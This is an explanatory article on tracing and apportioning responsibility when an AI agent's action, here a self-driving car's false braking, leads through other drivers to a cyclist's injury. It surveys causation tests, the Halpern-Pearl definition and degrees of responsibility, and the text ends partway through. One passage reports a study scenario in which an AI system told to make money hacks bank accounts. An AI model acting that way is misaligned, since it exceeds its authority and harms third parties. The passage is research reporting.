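# Attributing Harm When an AI Agent's Action Sets Off a Chain of Reactions

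## What makes harm at the end of a chain hard to attribute?

Attributing harm means finding out which acts led to an injury and deciding who should be held responsible for them. This is fairly simple when one person injures another directly, but harder when an act injures someone only because other people or machines reacted to it. An AI system can now be responsible for the first act or any of the reactions. Philosophers, lawyers, crash investigators and software engineers have each developed methods for analyzing such chains, many of them long before AI agents existed.

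A traffic accident illustrates most of the difficulty. Car A, which drives itself, brakes hard although the road ahead is clear. Driver B, following at a safe distance, brakes and stops. Driver C, behind B, is too close and looking at a phone. C looks up late, swerves to miss B's car and hits D, a cyclist. Car A never touches anyone. Its braking is the *triggering act*, the action by an AI system that starts the chain. B and C are *intermediate actors*, whose reactions link the braking to D's injury.

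People tend to merge three questions about such an accident: what caused the injury, who must pay for it, and what to repair afterwards. These questions can have different answers. For example, C might owe D all of the damages, while the most useful repair is to the braking software in car A.

### Who stands behind an AI agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as an AI model that developers have combined with tools, such as memory, a web browser or control of a computer, so that it can plan and act towards a goal with much less human oversight. The tools, and the code that connects them to the model, are called scaffolding. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition, and instead lists common features of agents, namely some ability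 to plan, decide and act independently over several steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from an older and broader textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them is an agent, including Car A, whether or not it contains a language model.

Several parties are involved in what an agent does. The *developer* builds and trains the model. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use. The *user* asks the agent to do something, and a *tool provider* supplies a service that the agent calls along the way, such as a map or a payment system. IMDA adds platform providers and app developers between the model's developer and the deployer, and notes that one organisation can hold several of these roles. The user can also be another AI system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*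 gives the example of a chatbot that passes a person's medical question to a specialist medical agent and so becomes that agent's user.

Sources use different terms for the parties involved. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" only for an intermediate firm that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and "user" for whoever puts the result to work. They also include a party that most lists omit, the recipient, who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. D is close to being a recipient, though the AI's action affected D through two other drivers.

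Assigning these roles in a real incident takes some care. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats an organisation that runs a system on other people as the deployer, and separately marks cases in which a private person used a system for personal ends. So a taxi company that operates car A is its deployer, while a private owner driving it falls under personal use. To find an upstream provider, the study's coders first identify the component that failed, or that the harm acted through, and then ask who supplied it. If car A braked because its radar registered an overhead sign as an obstacle, the upstream provider would be whoever made the radar or the software that reads it, a firm that D has probably never heard of.

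Knowledge is divided among the parties, as the roles are. Reed and colleagues write that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own purposes but may not know about limitations that people earlier in the chain have already found. Some risks can't be assigned to a single party because they arise only when components are combined. For example, a perception system that tolerates false alarms could be harmless with gentle brakes but dangerous with brakes tuned to respond sharply, and those sharper brakes could be harmless with a better perception system.

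Proposals disagree about who should answer for the result. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates an agent into a coordinating wrapper, a language model and independent tools. It gives the wrapper the duty to reject false results from tools and to clean up any mess involving third parties, while the end user bears final responsibility for having used the chain at all. Software owns nothing and cannot pay D's hospital bill, so the wrapper's duty has to pass to a person or company. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible, but argue that putting the full burden on any one party makes it liable for things it could neither know nor control.

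### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility* opens with a plastic bottle on a beach, which raises two questions: how did it get here, and who is responsible? Answering the first question is *tracing*. For D's accident, it means establishing speeds, distances, the state of car A's sensors and what C's phone was doing, and the findings should be the same whichever country's law applies. *Apportionment* divides liability for the harm among the parties. It depends on the tracing and also on rules that tracing cannot reveal.

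"Responsible" has at least three senses. To be *causally* responsible is to have contributed to the outcome on a particular occasion, which philosophers call actual causation. This differs from a general tendency. It can be true that sudden braking causes collisions and still be unclear whether this braking caused this injury, and philosophers have devised formal tests for the second question. B's stationary car contributed to the outcome because C swerved to avoid it, but hardly anyone would blame B.

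Moral responsibility requires more than causation. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, adopt three conditions from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. The agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must be causally related to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. C meets all three, at least for the decision to look at a phone. B fails the third, because the alternative to stopping was to hit car A. Car A could have kept driving, but it is very doubtful that its software meets the first condition. Any blame must then fall on people, and it will depend on what they knew. Utrecht University points out that someone who did not and could not know the consequences is less blameworthy, even when their causal responsibility is high, but that choosing not to find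 out does not reduce blame. A developer who left many complaints about sudden braking unread could not easily use ignorance as an excuse.

*Legal* responsibility means liability, the duty to pay or to accept a penalty. Dastani and Yazdanpanah report a legal view that ties liability to acting knowingly and preferring the result. That view suits some crimes better than road accidents, where carelessness is generally enough. For agents and machines, Reed and colleagues emphasize which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. The law also limits how far along a chain liability extends, which lawyers call *proximate cause*.

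### What the links consist of

Some links are mechanical, such as brake pads slowing car A or C's bumper striking D's bicycle. An investigator can often calculate these from masses, speeds and tyre marks, and they involve no decision-maker to question.

Human reactions are different because the person could have reacted otherwise. B and C both met a car stopping in front of them, and only one of them stopped. People also judge a chain differently when it includes a human act. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré about a person who throws a lit cigarette into a shrub. If wind then spreads the fire, people are more likely to trace the damage back to the cigarette, but if somebody pours petrol on the flames, they attribute it to the petrol. Cheung and colleagues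 also ran an experiment in which 90 participants in Britain read about a man named Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman, and Ben kills her. When causal responsibility was rescaled to sum to 100, Ben received 58.4 and Adam 41.6. The result suggests that people assign more responsibility to the later human act. It applies only loosely to the road, since Ben carried out a plan he shared with Adam, while C was reacting to a surprise.

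The remaining kind of link is a reaction by another automated system. Suppose B's car has automatic emergency braking, and the software stops the car before B's foot moves. The reaction follows from thresholds that engineers chose months or years earlier, so this link leads back to a second developer with its own supply chain. The first version of IMDA's framework, published in January 2026, gives a hypothetical example without vehicles, in which an agent in a supply chain makes up an inventory figure. Other agents receive the figure and order far too much or too little stock, though each may have processed its input as designed.

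One chain often mixes all three kinds of link, and a single link can belong to more than one kind. If B's foot and B's software both acted within the same half second, the link is partly human and partly automated, and only good records will show which acted first.

### Why people name one cause

D's injury depended on many conditions. Car A had to brake, C had to be too close and looking at a phone, and D had to be riding at that spot, on a road with no barrier between cars and bicycles. In the story as told, D would have ridden home if any one of these conditions had not held. If asked for "the" cause, though, most people would probably name C's phone, a few would add car A, and none would name the cyclist's route or the missing barrier. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues call the difficulty of explaining such choices the causal selection problem.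 They illustrate it with two cars that collide after one runs a red light, where the other car's passage through green was just as necessary for the collision.

Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that people follow regular patterns when they favour some causes over others. This is a reply to the philosopher David Lewis, who thought these preferences too capricious to theorise about and had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". When an outcome needs two factors together, people favour the abnormal one, whether it is rare or breaks a rule. In one scenario, staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but professors may not. A staff member and a professor each take one, leaving the secretary without a pen when an important message comes in. People rate the professor as more of a cause. The pattern reverses when either factor would have been enough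 alone, and people give the more normal one the higher rating.

Icard and colleagues expressed this pattern as a formula, which Woodward sets out. When an outcome needs two factors together, the strength of one factor is the probability that it is absent, plus the probability that it is present multiplied by the probability that the other is present. The first term reflects how necessary the factor is, and the second how nearly sufficient. Suppose, with invented figures, that one driver in ten follows too closely while reading a phone, and that a cyclist is on this stretch of road half the time. Although both were necessary, the driver scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the cyclist only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

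Psychologists dispute why people tend to pick a rule-breaking event as the cause of an outcome. Some think people want to blame someone and bend their causal judgment to fit. Others think a broken rule draws attention to the alternative in which nobody broke it. Henne and colleagues tested the two accounts with videos of colliding balls and a moving paddle. They told 275 participants that the balls were not supposed to collide, or that the paddle was not supposed to move as it did, and stopped each video before a ball reached the goal. Participants still tended to pick the rule-breaking event as the one that would cause the goal, although there was no person to blame and no outcome yet. In a further experiment, making the objects seem more like agents did not change the effect. These results favour the second account, at least for balls and paddles. When a cyclist has been injured, the wish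 to blame may well add to the effect.

People's choice of cause also depends on which candidates an account lists. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, and the system hacked bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 79.5 as a cause and the user at 50.9. When the user had asked for the hacking, the ratings were 62.2 for the AI and 82 for the user. Another group read the original story with the AI divided into a language model that planned and a tool that executed. The user's rating fell to 25, though the user had done the same thing. C may therefore seem less of a cause of D's accident when an account lists a radar, a perception program and a braking controller than when it mentions only "the car".

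Woodward's analysis suggests that people may select one cause among several partly to single out the factor most worth changing, though he finds that their choices do not always serve this purpose. C's phone is a reasonable target for traffic police, but the fault in car A may be present in every vehicle running the same software. *The Food Warden*, a 2017 study of responsibility in synthetic biology, similarly notes that the most direct causes attract attention first, while causes further back often matter more for prevention.

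### How hindsight straightens a chain

Before the accident, each step in the chain could have led to something else. Suppose, again with invented figures, that when car A brakes for nothing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a distracted driver is close behind the car that stops, a 1 in 5 chance that this driver swerves, and a 1 in 50 chance that a cyclist is in the way. The probability of the whole sequence is 1 in 5,000. Someone who learns the ending first sees the three events that happened and easily forgets the 4,999 brakings after which they did not all happen, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

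Studies of blame have trouble excluding hindsight. Carro and Lagnado's participants read a version of the hacking story in which the developer had seen the danger in testing and released the system anyway. After reading that the money was gone, they rated the developer as having more foresight of the harm than the user who ordered it. *The Food Warden* comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its participants assigned a meat retailer limited responsibility for preventing harm in advance, and much more once they had followed a scenario in which children fell ill. But preventing harm and answering for it are different duties, so hindsight may not explain the whole shift.

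A long chain can also be more foreseeable than the calculation for a single event suggests. If a fleet of cars like A brakes for nothing 10,000 times a year, we would expect about two injuries of this kind annually, based on the same figures. The fleet's operator could have expected someone to be injured this way without being able to predict that it would be D, or on which road or day. Whether the harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it, and Cheung and colleagues report that judges have not agreed on how specific the description should be.

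## When does an early act count as a cause of a later harm?

The usual test of whether an act caused a harm is the *but-for test*, which counts the act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Halpern (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for harm, and traces the idea to David Hume in 1748. The test relies on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. D would have ridden home if car A had not braked, so the braking was a cause, even though two other drivers came between it and the injury. Engineers apply much the same test, one step at a time, to find an AI agent's *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

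In most accidents the but-for test is all anyone needs. It goes wrong when something else was ready to bring about the same harm.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Because the forest would still have burned if one of them had been absent, neither passes the but-for test, and the fire seems to have no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

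*Preemption* occurs when one cause produces the harm before a backup cause can. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test, just as the match did. But unlike the match and the lightning, the two throws don't have equal standing as causes. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

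In 1925 James McLaughlin published a puzzle in which it is much harder to say who caused the death. A traveller is about to enter a desert. X secretly empties his water keg and weights it with salt. Y, who thinks the keg holds water, steals it in the desert, and the traveller dies of thirst. Either act alone would have left him just as thirsty.

Talbert's *Responsibility without Causation, Luck, and Dying of Thirst* discusses later versions of the story. In Hart and Honoré's version, X poisons the water instead of emptying the keg. They concluded that nobody can confidently say who killed the traveller, because each enemy's act cancels the other's. Y's theft saved him from the poison, and because of the poison, Y took nothing that could have kept him alive. J. L. Mackie, in whose version Y punctures the can, disagreed. He thought that Y didn't cause the general fact that the traveller died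 on the journey, but did cause his actual death, from lack of water. Talbert thinks the answer depends partly on the poison, and that Mackie is probably right if it acts slowly and the water would still have quenched the traveller's thirst.

The salt version has proved harder. Carolina Sartorio argues that neither enemy caused the death, and that its cause was the fact that either the emptying or the theft happened. Talbert suggests that the case is difficult because the traveller died from a lack of water. Missing water looks the same whoever removed it, whereas fire and flooding leave different damage in a house. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle, and Kahn (2024) returns to the salt version.

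### The NESS test

Hart and Honoré described a test that does not require the harm to depend on the act alone, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later worked it out in detail. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions. The conditions must have actually existed and together been enough to produce the harm, but not enough without the act. The match by itself is such a set, and so is the lightning, so both caused the fire. For D's injury, a sufficient set contains car A's braking, C's phone and short following distance, and D's presence on the road, and the set would not be sufficient if any of these were removed. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that a fuller statement of the account also covers acts that lead to the harm through a series of such steps.

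Preemption is harder to handle. In an example that Wright discussed, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David killed her, but "Claire poisoned the tea" and "Pamela drank it" seem to form a set of conditions sufficient for her death, and Claire's act is a necessary element of that set. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect, and she was already dead.

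Halpern agrees that this fact matters but doesn't see how it helps the test. Anyone who drinks fatal poison ends up dead, either from the poison or because something else killed them first, so adding "Pamela was alive when it took effect" doesn't make the set any more sufficient. And if that condition belongs in the set, others may too, such as that Pamela has no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote. The underlying problem is that Wright never defined "sufficient", and Halpern believes that a proper definition needs causal models. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already used such models to write a test inspired by Wright's, and gave conditions under which its verdicts match those of the definition described next.

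### The accident in equations

Halpern and fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl define actual causation in *Causes and Explanations*. Their definition has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) presents the latest and simplest. All three start from a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others.

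Five variables are enough for D's accident. Each equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Brake* stands for car A's hard braking, *Stop* for B's car coming to a stop in C's path, *Phone* for C driving too close while looking at a phone, *Swerve* for C's swerve and *Injury* for D's injury. The equations are:

- Stop = Brake
- Swerve = Stop × Phone
- Injury = Swerve

Circumstances outside the model set Brake and Phone to 1. D's presence on the road is also part of the background. Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. To find out what would have happened if B's car had not been standing there, an investigator replaces the equation for Stop with Stop = 0 and recalculates. Swerve and Injury become 0. Brake stays at 1, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

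Under the 2015 definition, an event (or a combination of events) X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one changes X and holds everything in W at the value it actually had, the outcome does not happen.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets conditions 1 and 2.

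Condition 3 excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. Condition 2 is the main requirement, and when W is empty it is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

Car A's braking, B's stationary car and C's inattention all meet the three conditions with W empty, because setting any one of Brake, Stop or Phone to 0 makes Injury 0. The conditions don't refer to fault, so B's car counts as a cause of D's injury even though B did nothing wrong.

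### A second car with the same fault

In a variation of this case, another car, E, runs the same software and drives at a normal distance ahead of A. E also brakes for no reason, one second after A does, when B is already stopping. If A had not braked when it did, it would have had to stop for E a second later. B would then have stopped behind A, and C would still have swerved into D.

Car A's false braking now fails the but-for test. So does car E's, because A had already braked. The developer's mistake in the software still passes, since neither car would have braked without it, but anyone who uses the test to decide whether *this* car caused the injury gets the wrong answer.

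To handle this with the Halpern-Pearl definition, the model needs to distinguish an early stop from a late one. Let *EarlyStop* be 1 if B begins to stop when A brakes, *LateStop* be 1 if B begins a second later, and *SecondBrake* be 1 if E brakes. The equations become:

- EarlyStop = Brake
- LateStop = SecondBrake × (1 − EarlyStop)
- Swerve = Phone × (EarlyStop + LateStop)
- Injury = Swerve

The values in four scenarios, with C on the phone in each, are as follows.

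| Scenario | Brake | SecondBrake | EarlyStop | LateStop | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A does not brake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A does not brake, LateStop held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E does not brake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A's braking fails the but-for test, shown in the second row. In the third row, the investigator holds LateStop at its actual value of 0 and the injury no longer occurs, so A's braking is a cause. E's braking is not, because B would still have made the early stop without it, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change that. Halpern solves the bottle example the same way, by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

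This works only if the model contains a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause. Halpern compares such a variable to evidence in court. A lawyer might show which gunman fired the fatal shot by pointing to the side on which the bullet entered. In the road example, the variable might be the time B's brake lights came on. If nobody recorded that time to within a second, the definition is no less correct, but an investigator may be unable to apply it.

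The 2015 definition treats overdetermination differently. The match and the lightning together are the cause, and neither is a cause by itself. Each is "part of a cause", which Halpern thinks is often what people mean by "cause" in ordinary speech. In a pollution example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is a cause and the smaller one isn't, although for legal purposes we would typically want to count both. For such cases Halpern uses a *degree of responsibility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close an act was to being decisive.

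The definition also applies to the desert traveller. Suppose that X poisons the traveller's keg of water and Y steals it, and that the poisoned water would still have quenched his thirst. If we hold fixed the fact that he never drank any poison and undo the theft, he lives, so Y is a cause of his death and X is not. Mackie reaches the same verdict, and *Probabilistic cause and the thirsty traveler* (2002) reaches it through a probabilistic analysis. If X empties the keg instead of poisoning it, the case has the same form as the match and the lightning, and the two acts are a cause only in combination.

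The definition reached this form after a series of counterexamples. In one, A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, and a prisoner dies because C loads and fires another gun. The 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause of the death. The 2005 version corrected this with a more complicated condition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) criticises that condition for being fitted to examples, with no argument that it captures the intended idea of sufficiency. The 2015 version avoids the problem because it never changes anything except the suspected cause. Halpern admits to knowing no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can show at most that a definition is useful.

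### Does causation pass from link to link?

If we trace a harm back to an early act by checking each link in the chain separately, we assume that causation is *transitive*, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. The braking caused B to stop, the stop caused C to swerve and the swerve caused the injury, so on this assumption the braking caused the injury. David Lewis built transitivity into his theory of causation, partly to deal with preemption, but it seems to fail in some well-known examples.

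In an example by the philosopher Michael McDermott, a dog bites Jim's right hand. Jim was about to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right forefinger. Because of the bite, he uses his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused Jim to press with his left hand, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. Similarly, suppose B had been about to stop gently to let out a passenger, and car A's braking turned this into a hard stop. If C would have swerved around B's car in either case, the braking caused the hard stop and the stop caused D's injury, but the braking made no difference to D.

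In a story of Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. For the same reason, if car A's braking makes car B brake, and B's braking prevents a collision, A's braking does not get credit for B being unhurt. Hall also describes a patient, Billy, who has a disease that will not kill him. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Two doses would have been lethal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to do nothing, and doing nothing kept Billy alive. But Billy would also have been alive if Monday's doctor had not treated him.

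Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, proves that the inference is safe under certain conditions. Suppose that a first event is a but-for cause of a middle event, which is a but-for cause of a last one. Then the first is a but-for cause of the last if two things hold:

- Changing the first variable can give the middle variable any of its possible values.
- Every causal path from the first variable to the last goes through the middle one.

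The dog bite violates the first condition, because nothing the dog did could have stopped Jim from pressing the button. Billy's treatment violates the second, because Monday's dose affects his health directly as well as through the decision of Tuesday's doctor. The boulder also violates the second condition, because it both threatens the hiker and prompts the hiker to duck.

D's original accident, without car E, meets both conditions. Stop has only two values, and car A can produce either one by braking or driving on. If C could see only B's car, A influenced C only through B. The same reasoning applies to the swerve, so an investigator can safely check the chain one link at a time. If C could also see A's brake lights over B's roof, A could influence C by a second path, and checking each link would no longer be enough. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the braking might still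 be a cause, but the investigator would have to test the whole chain directly.

Halpern gives another set of conditions for chains in which every variable has a default state, as when a billiard ball stays still unless something hits it. But-for causation passes along such a chain if the second variable stays at its default whenever the first does, and the third stays at its default whenever the first two do. D's accident also fits this pattern if the default is that everyone drives on normally. Halpern suspects that most everyday chains meet conditions like these, which would explain why people assume that causation is transitive. The evidence for this is mainly introspection and an informal poll of colleagues.

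All these results concern but-for causes. With car E on the road, B's early stop is not a but-for cause of the injury, because a late stop would have replaced it. An investigator therefore can't use the link-by-link shortcut and has to apply the full definition to A's braking and D's injury.

### Who chooses the model?

The main objection to the Halpern-Pearl approach is that its verdicts depend on the model. B's car came out as a cause because the variable was whether B's car stood in C's path. If the variable is instead B's decision to brake, that decision is not a cause of the injury, because had B not braked, B's car would have run into car A and probably stood in C's path anyway.

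The forest fire is a more worrying example. Halpern shows that in the simplest model, the match and the lightning are each part of a cause. Adding variables for whether the fire came from the match alone, the lightning alone or both makes the match and the lightning each a cause. Adding only a variable for "match alone" makes the lightning a cause, and the match is no longer even part of one, though the fire itself is the same. In a lawsuit over two cars that braked at the same moment, an expert working for one manufacturer could clear its car by choosing variables this way.

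Halpern regards this as a strength, since the choice of variables reflects which differences one cares about. He gives the example of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a single-vehicle crash. Most people would focus on the alcohol, but a road engineer might focus on the sharp curve and a politician on the legal drinking age, and each could learn something useful. On this view, people who disagree about causes are often disagreeing about the model, and writing the model down shows them where. That is a fair answer when people have different purposes, but it does less to settle a dispute between two parties who both want to know who caused one injury. A court could at least ask what physical event each variable records. LateStop would pass this test, since B's brake lights either came on at that moment or did not, while "match alone" only combines the facts about the match and the lightning.

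The equations also sometimes leave out something that matters. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard has put in an antidote just in case. The assassin's decision and the antidote are each enough for the victim to survive. The equations have the same form as the ones for the match and the lightning, so any definition based on equations alone must treat the antidote like the match. But most people wouldn't call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, since there was no poison.

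Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore added a ranking of scenarios by how normal they are. An investigator may use a counterfactual scenario to establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what happened. This gives attractive results for D's accident. It would have been more normal for car A to keep going than to brake for no reason, and for C to watch the road, so both remain causes. Once A brakes, it is arguably less normal for B to keep going than to stop, so B is not a cause. Halpern mentions a similar rule in tort law. If a pedestrian who is crossing legally jumps out of a car's way and harms a bystander, the pedestrian is not liable, because a reasonable person would have done the same.

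Ranking scenarios by normality can also undo a good result. To show that A's braking was a cause despite car E, we had to consider a scenario in which E brakes and B does not react. Someone could reject that scenario as too abnormal, just as Halpern allows that someone might reject one in which Billy throws accurately and misses. Under the 2005 version, one could instead use a scenario in which Billy never throws. The 2015 version doesn't permit changing Billy's throw, so anyone who combines it with a strict view of normality can no longer conclude that Suzy broke the bottle.

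Halpern also acknowledges that the ranking may give the modeller too much freedom. A modeller can make any causal claim come out false by ranking the right scenarios as abnormal. The reply is that norms are not arbitrary, because they follow frequency, morality and convention, much as in the studies of causal selection described earlier. The law also supplies standards. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash and was weaker than the legal standard, it can count as a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the blame falls on the circumstances of the crash.

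This reply works best where the standards agree, and for C they may not. In the invented figures used earlier, one driver in ten follows too closely while reading a phone, so C's behaviour is fairly common, but it is also careless and in many places illegal. For car A, standards may not exist yet. A regulator could treat any false braking as a defect, or accept a certain number of cases per million kilometres because the same system also brakes for real obstacles.

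## How is responsibility divided when the links are decisions by other agents?

What B and C did depended on what they observed, whereas a falling domino can do only one thing when it is hit. Computer scientists use the word *policy* for a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. A simple braking system's policy may be a few thresholds. An AI agent built on a language model also has a policy, but nobody has written it down, and it may produce different actions from the same input.

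Policies matter because tracing relies on counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if car A had driven on, an investigator must ask how B would have reacted. The equation Stop = Brake in the previous section is a very simple policy for B. But the Halpern-Pearl definition also lets an investigator hold a person's action fixed while changing what they saw, which can give strange results.

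### When the other agent would have acted differently

Suppose a bodyguard suspects that someone will poison a guest at dinner. The bodyguard has one dose of antidote and can put it in the guest's water or wine. An assassin is watching and will poison whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, so the assassin poisons the wine, and the guest dies.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic use this story against the Halpern-Pearl definition in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022). If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the guest lives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no influence on the outcome. Ranking scenarios by normality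 doesn't solve the problem. It would be abnormal for this assassin to poison the drink that contains the antidote, but if we exclude such scenarios, nothing counts as a cause of the death under any of the three versions of the definition, not even the poisoning.

The but-for test has a different problem. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a guest's water and always takes them unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and so does nothing at the second. To save the guest, we would have to change both actions, because an assassin who skipped the first chance would use the second. Under the test, the poisoning and the later decision to leave the water alone are therefore a joint cause of the death, even though it is odd to say that leaving the water alone helped to kill the guest.

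The model in the paper's title describes several agents who act step by step, each seeing only part of the situation. Each agent has an *information state*, which contains everything its policy takes into account at that moment. For B, this might be the speed of B's car, the distance to car A and whether A's brake lights are on. Triantafyllou and colleagues use information states to repair the but-for test:

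1. Find a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different.
2. For each action in the set, ask whether the agent would still have had the same information in the changed version of events.
3. If so, the action is part of the cause. If not, it is only a *contingency*, a condition under which the cause makes a difference.

The first poisoning is then the cause of the guest's death, and the later decision is a contingency, because the assassin would have found clean water. In the bodyguard's story, changing the assassin's action is enough by itself, so the bodyguard is not a cause.

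For D's original accident, the repaired test gives the same causes as before. It does less well when car E is on the road. A's braking still counts as a cause, with B's late stop as a contingency. But A's braking and E's braking form another smallest set, and neither car would have had different information, so the two also count as a joint cause. The Halpern-Pearl definition had excluded E's braking, which made no difference.

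Working out what an agent would have done is also hard when its policy involves chance. Two models can assign the same probability to every action and still imply different outcomes on a particular occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by choosing a class of models that excludes one kind of implausible answer, and they warn that the choice can greatly affect which causes one finds.

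They also tested how often the definitions go wrong, using a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. They simulated 50 games for each of five deck sizes and looked for the plays that had caused one team not to win. With six cards per player, the team made 12 plays. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition treated two or more plays as parts of causes when they should have been contingencies, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility, a measure explained below, by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method of calculation. These are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones. The researchers also knew every player's policy and every chance event, which an investigator of a real accident would not.

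### Who could have prevented the harm?

Another way to analyse a chain of decisions is to ask what each agent could have achieved. An agent has a *strategy* to avoid an outcome if some plan open to it would have avoided the outcome, given how the others would have behaved. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a causal model into a game in which the agents move in causal order, so that each can react to earlier moves. For groups without idle members, it proves that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid it while everyone else followed their usual policies.

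The example is a car with an obstacle detector, a driving assistant and a distracted human driver. The detector signals an obstacle and the assistant brakes in time. The signal is a but-for cause of the car not colliding, and sending no signal was a "strategy" available to the detector that would have led to a collision. The result is less useful for causes that appear only when we hold other facts fixed, as A's braking did when car E was on the road. An investigator can use the game to confirm such a cause but not to find it, because they must already know which facts to hold fixed.

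An agent can also contribute to a harm without being able to prevent it, or the reverse. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) illustrates this with an attempted murder. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have. The verdicts are as follows.

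| Party | Contributed by acting | Could have prevented it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

B is much like the waiter. B's stop contributed to D's injury, but B's car would probably have blocked C's path even if B had not braked. A regulator that ignored complaints about sudden braking would be more like the guard. Car A and C are in both columns.

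The guard has a "no" in the first column because this framework never treats doing nothing as a cause. The but-for test would count the guard's inaction. The framework also does not take into account what the parties knew. The innocent waiter has no combined responsibility only because a killer was ready to serve the drink instead. Without the killer, the waiter would have a "yes" in both columns, despite knowing no more about the poison.

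### Degrees of responsibility and the dilution problem

Karimian and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility within a group. Chockler and Halpern had proposed a numerical measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An act's degree of responsibility is 0 if the act was not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things one would have to change to make the act decisive. They based this measure on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets an investigator change other events as well as hold them fixed.

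Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 1/6. If the actual result had been 6–5, each winning voter's degree would be 1. If it had been 1001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

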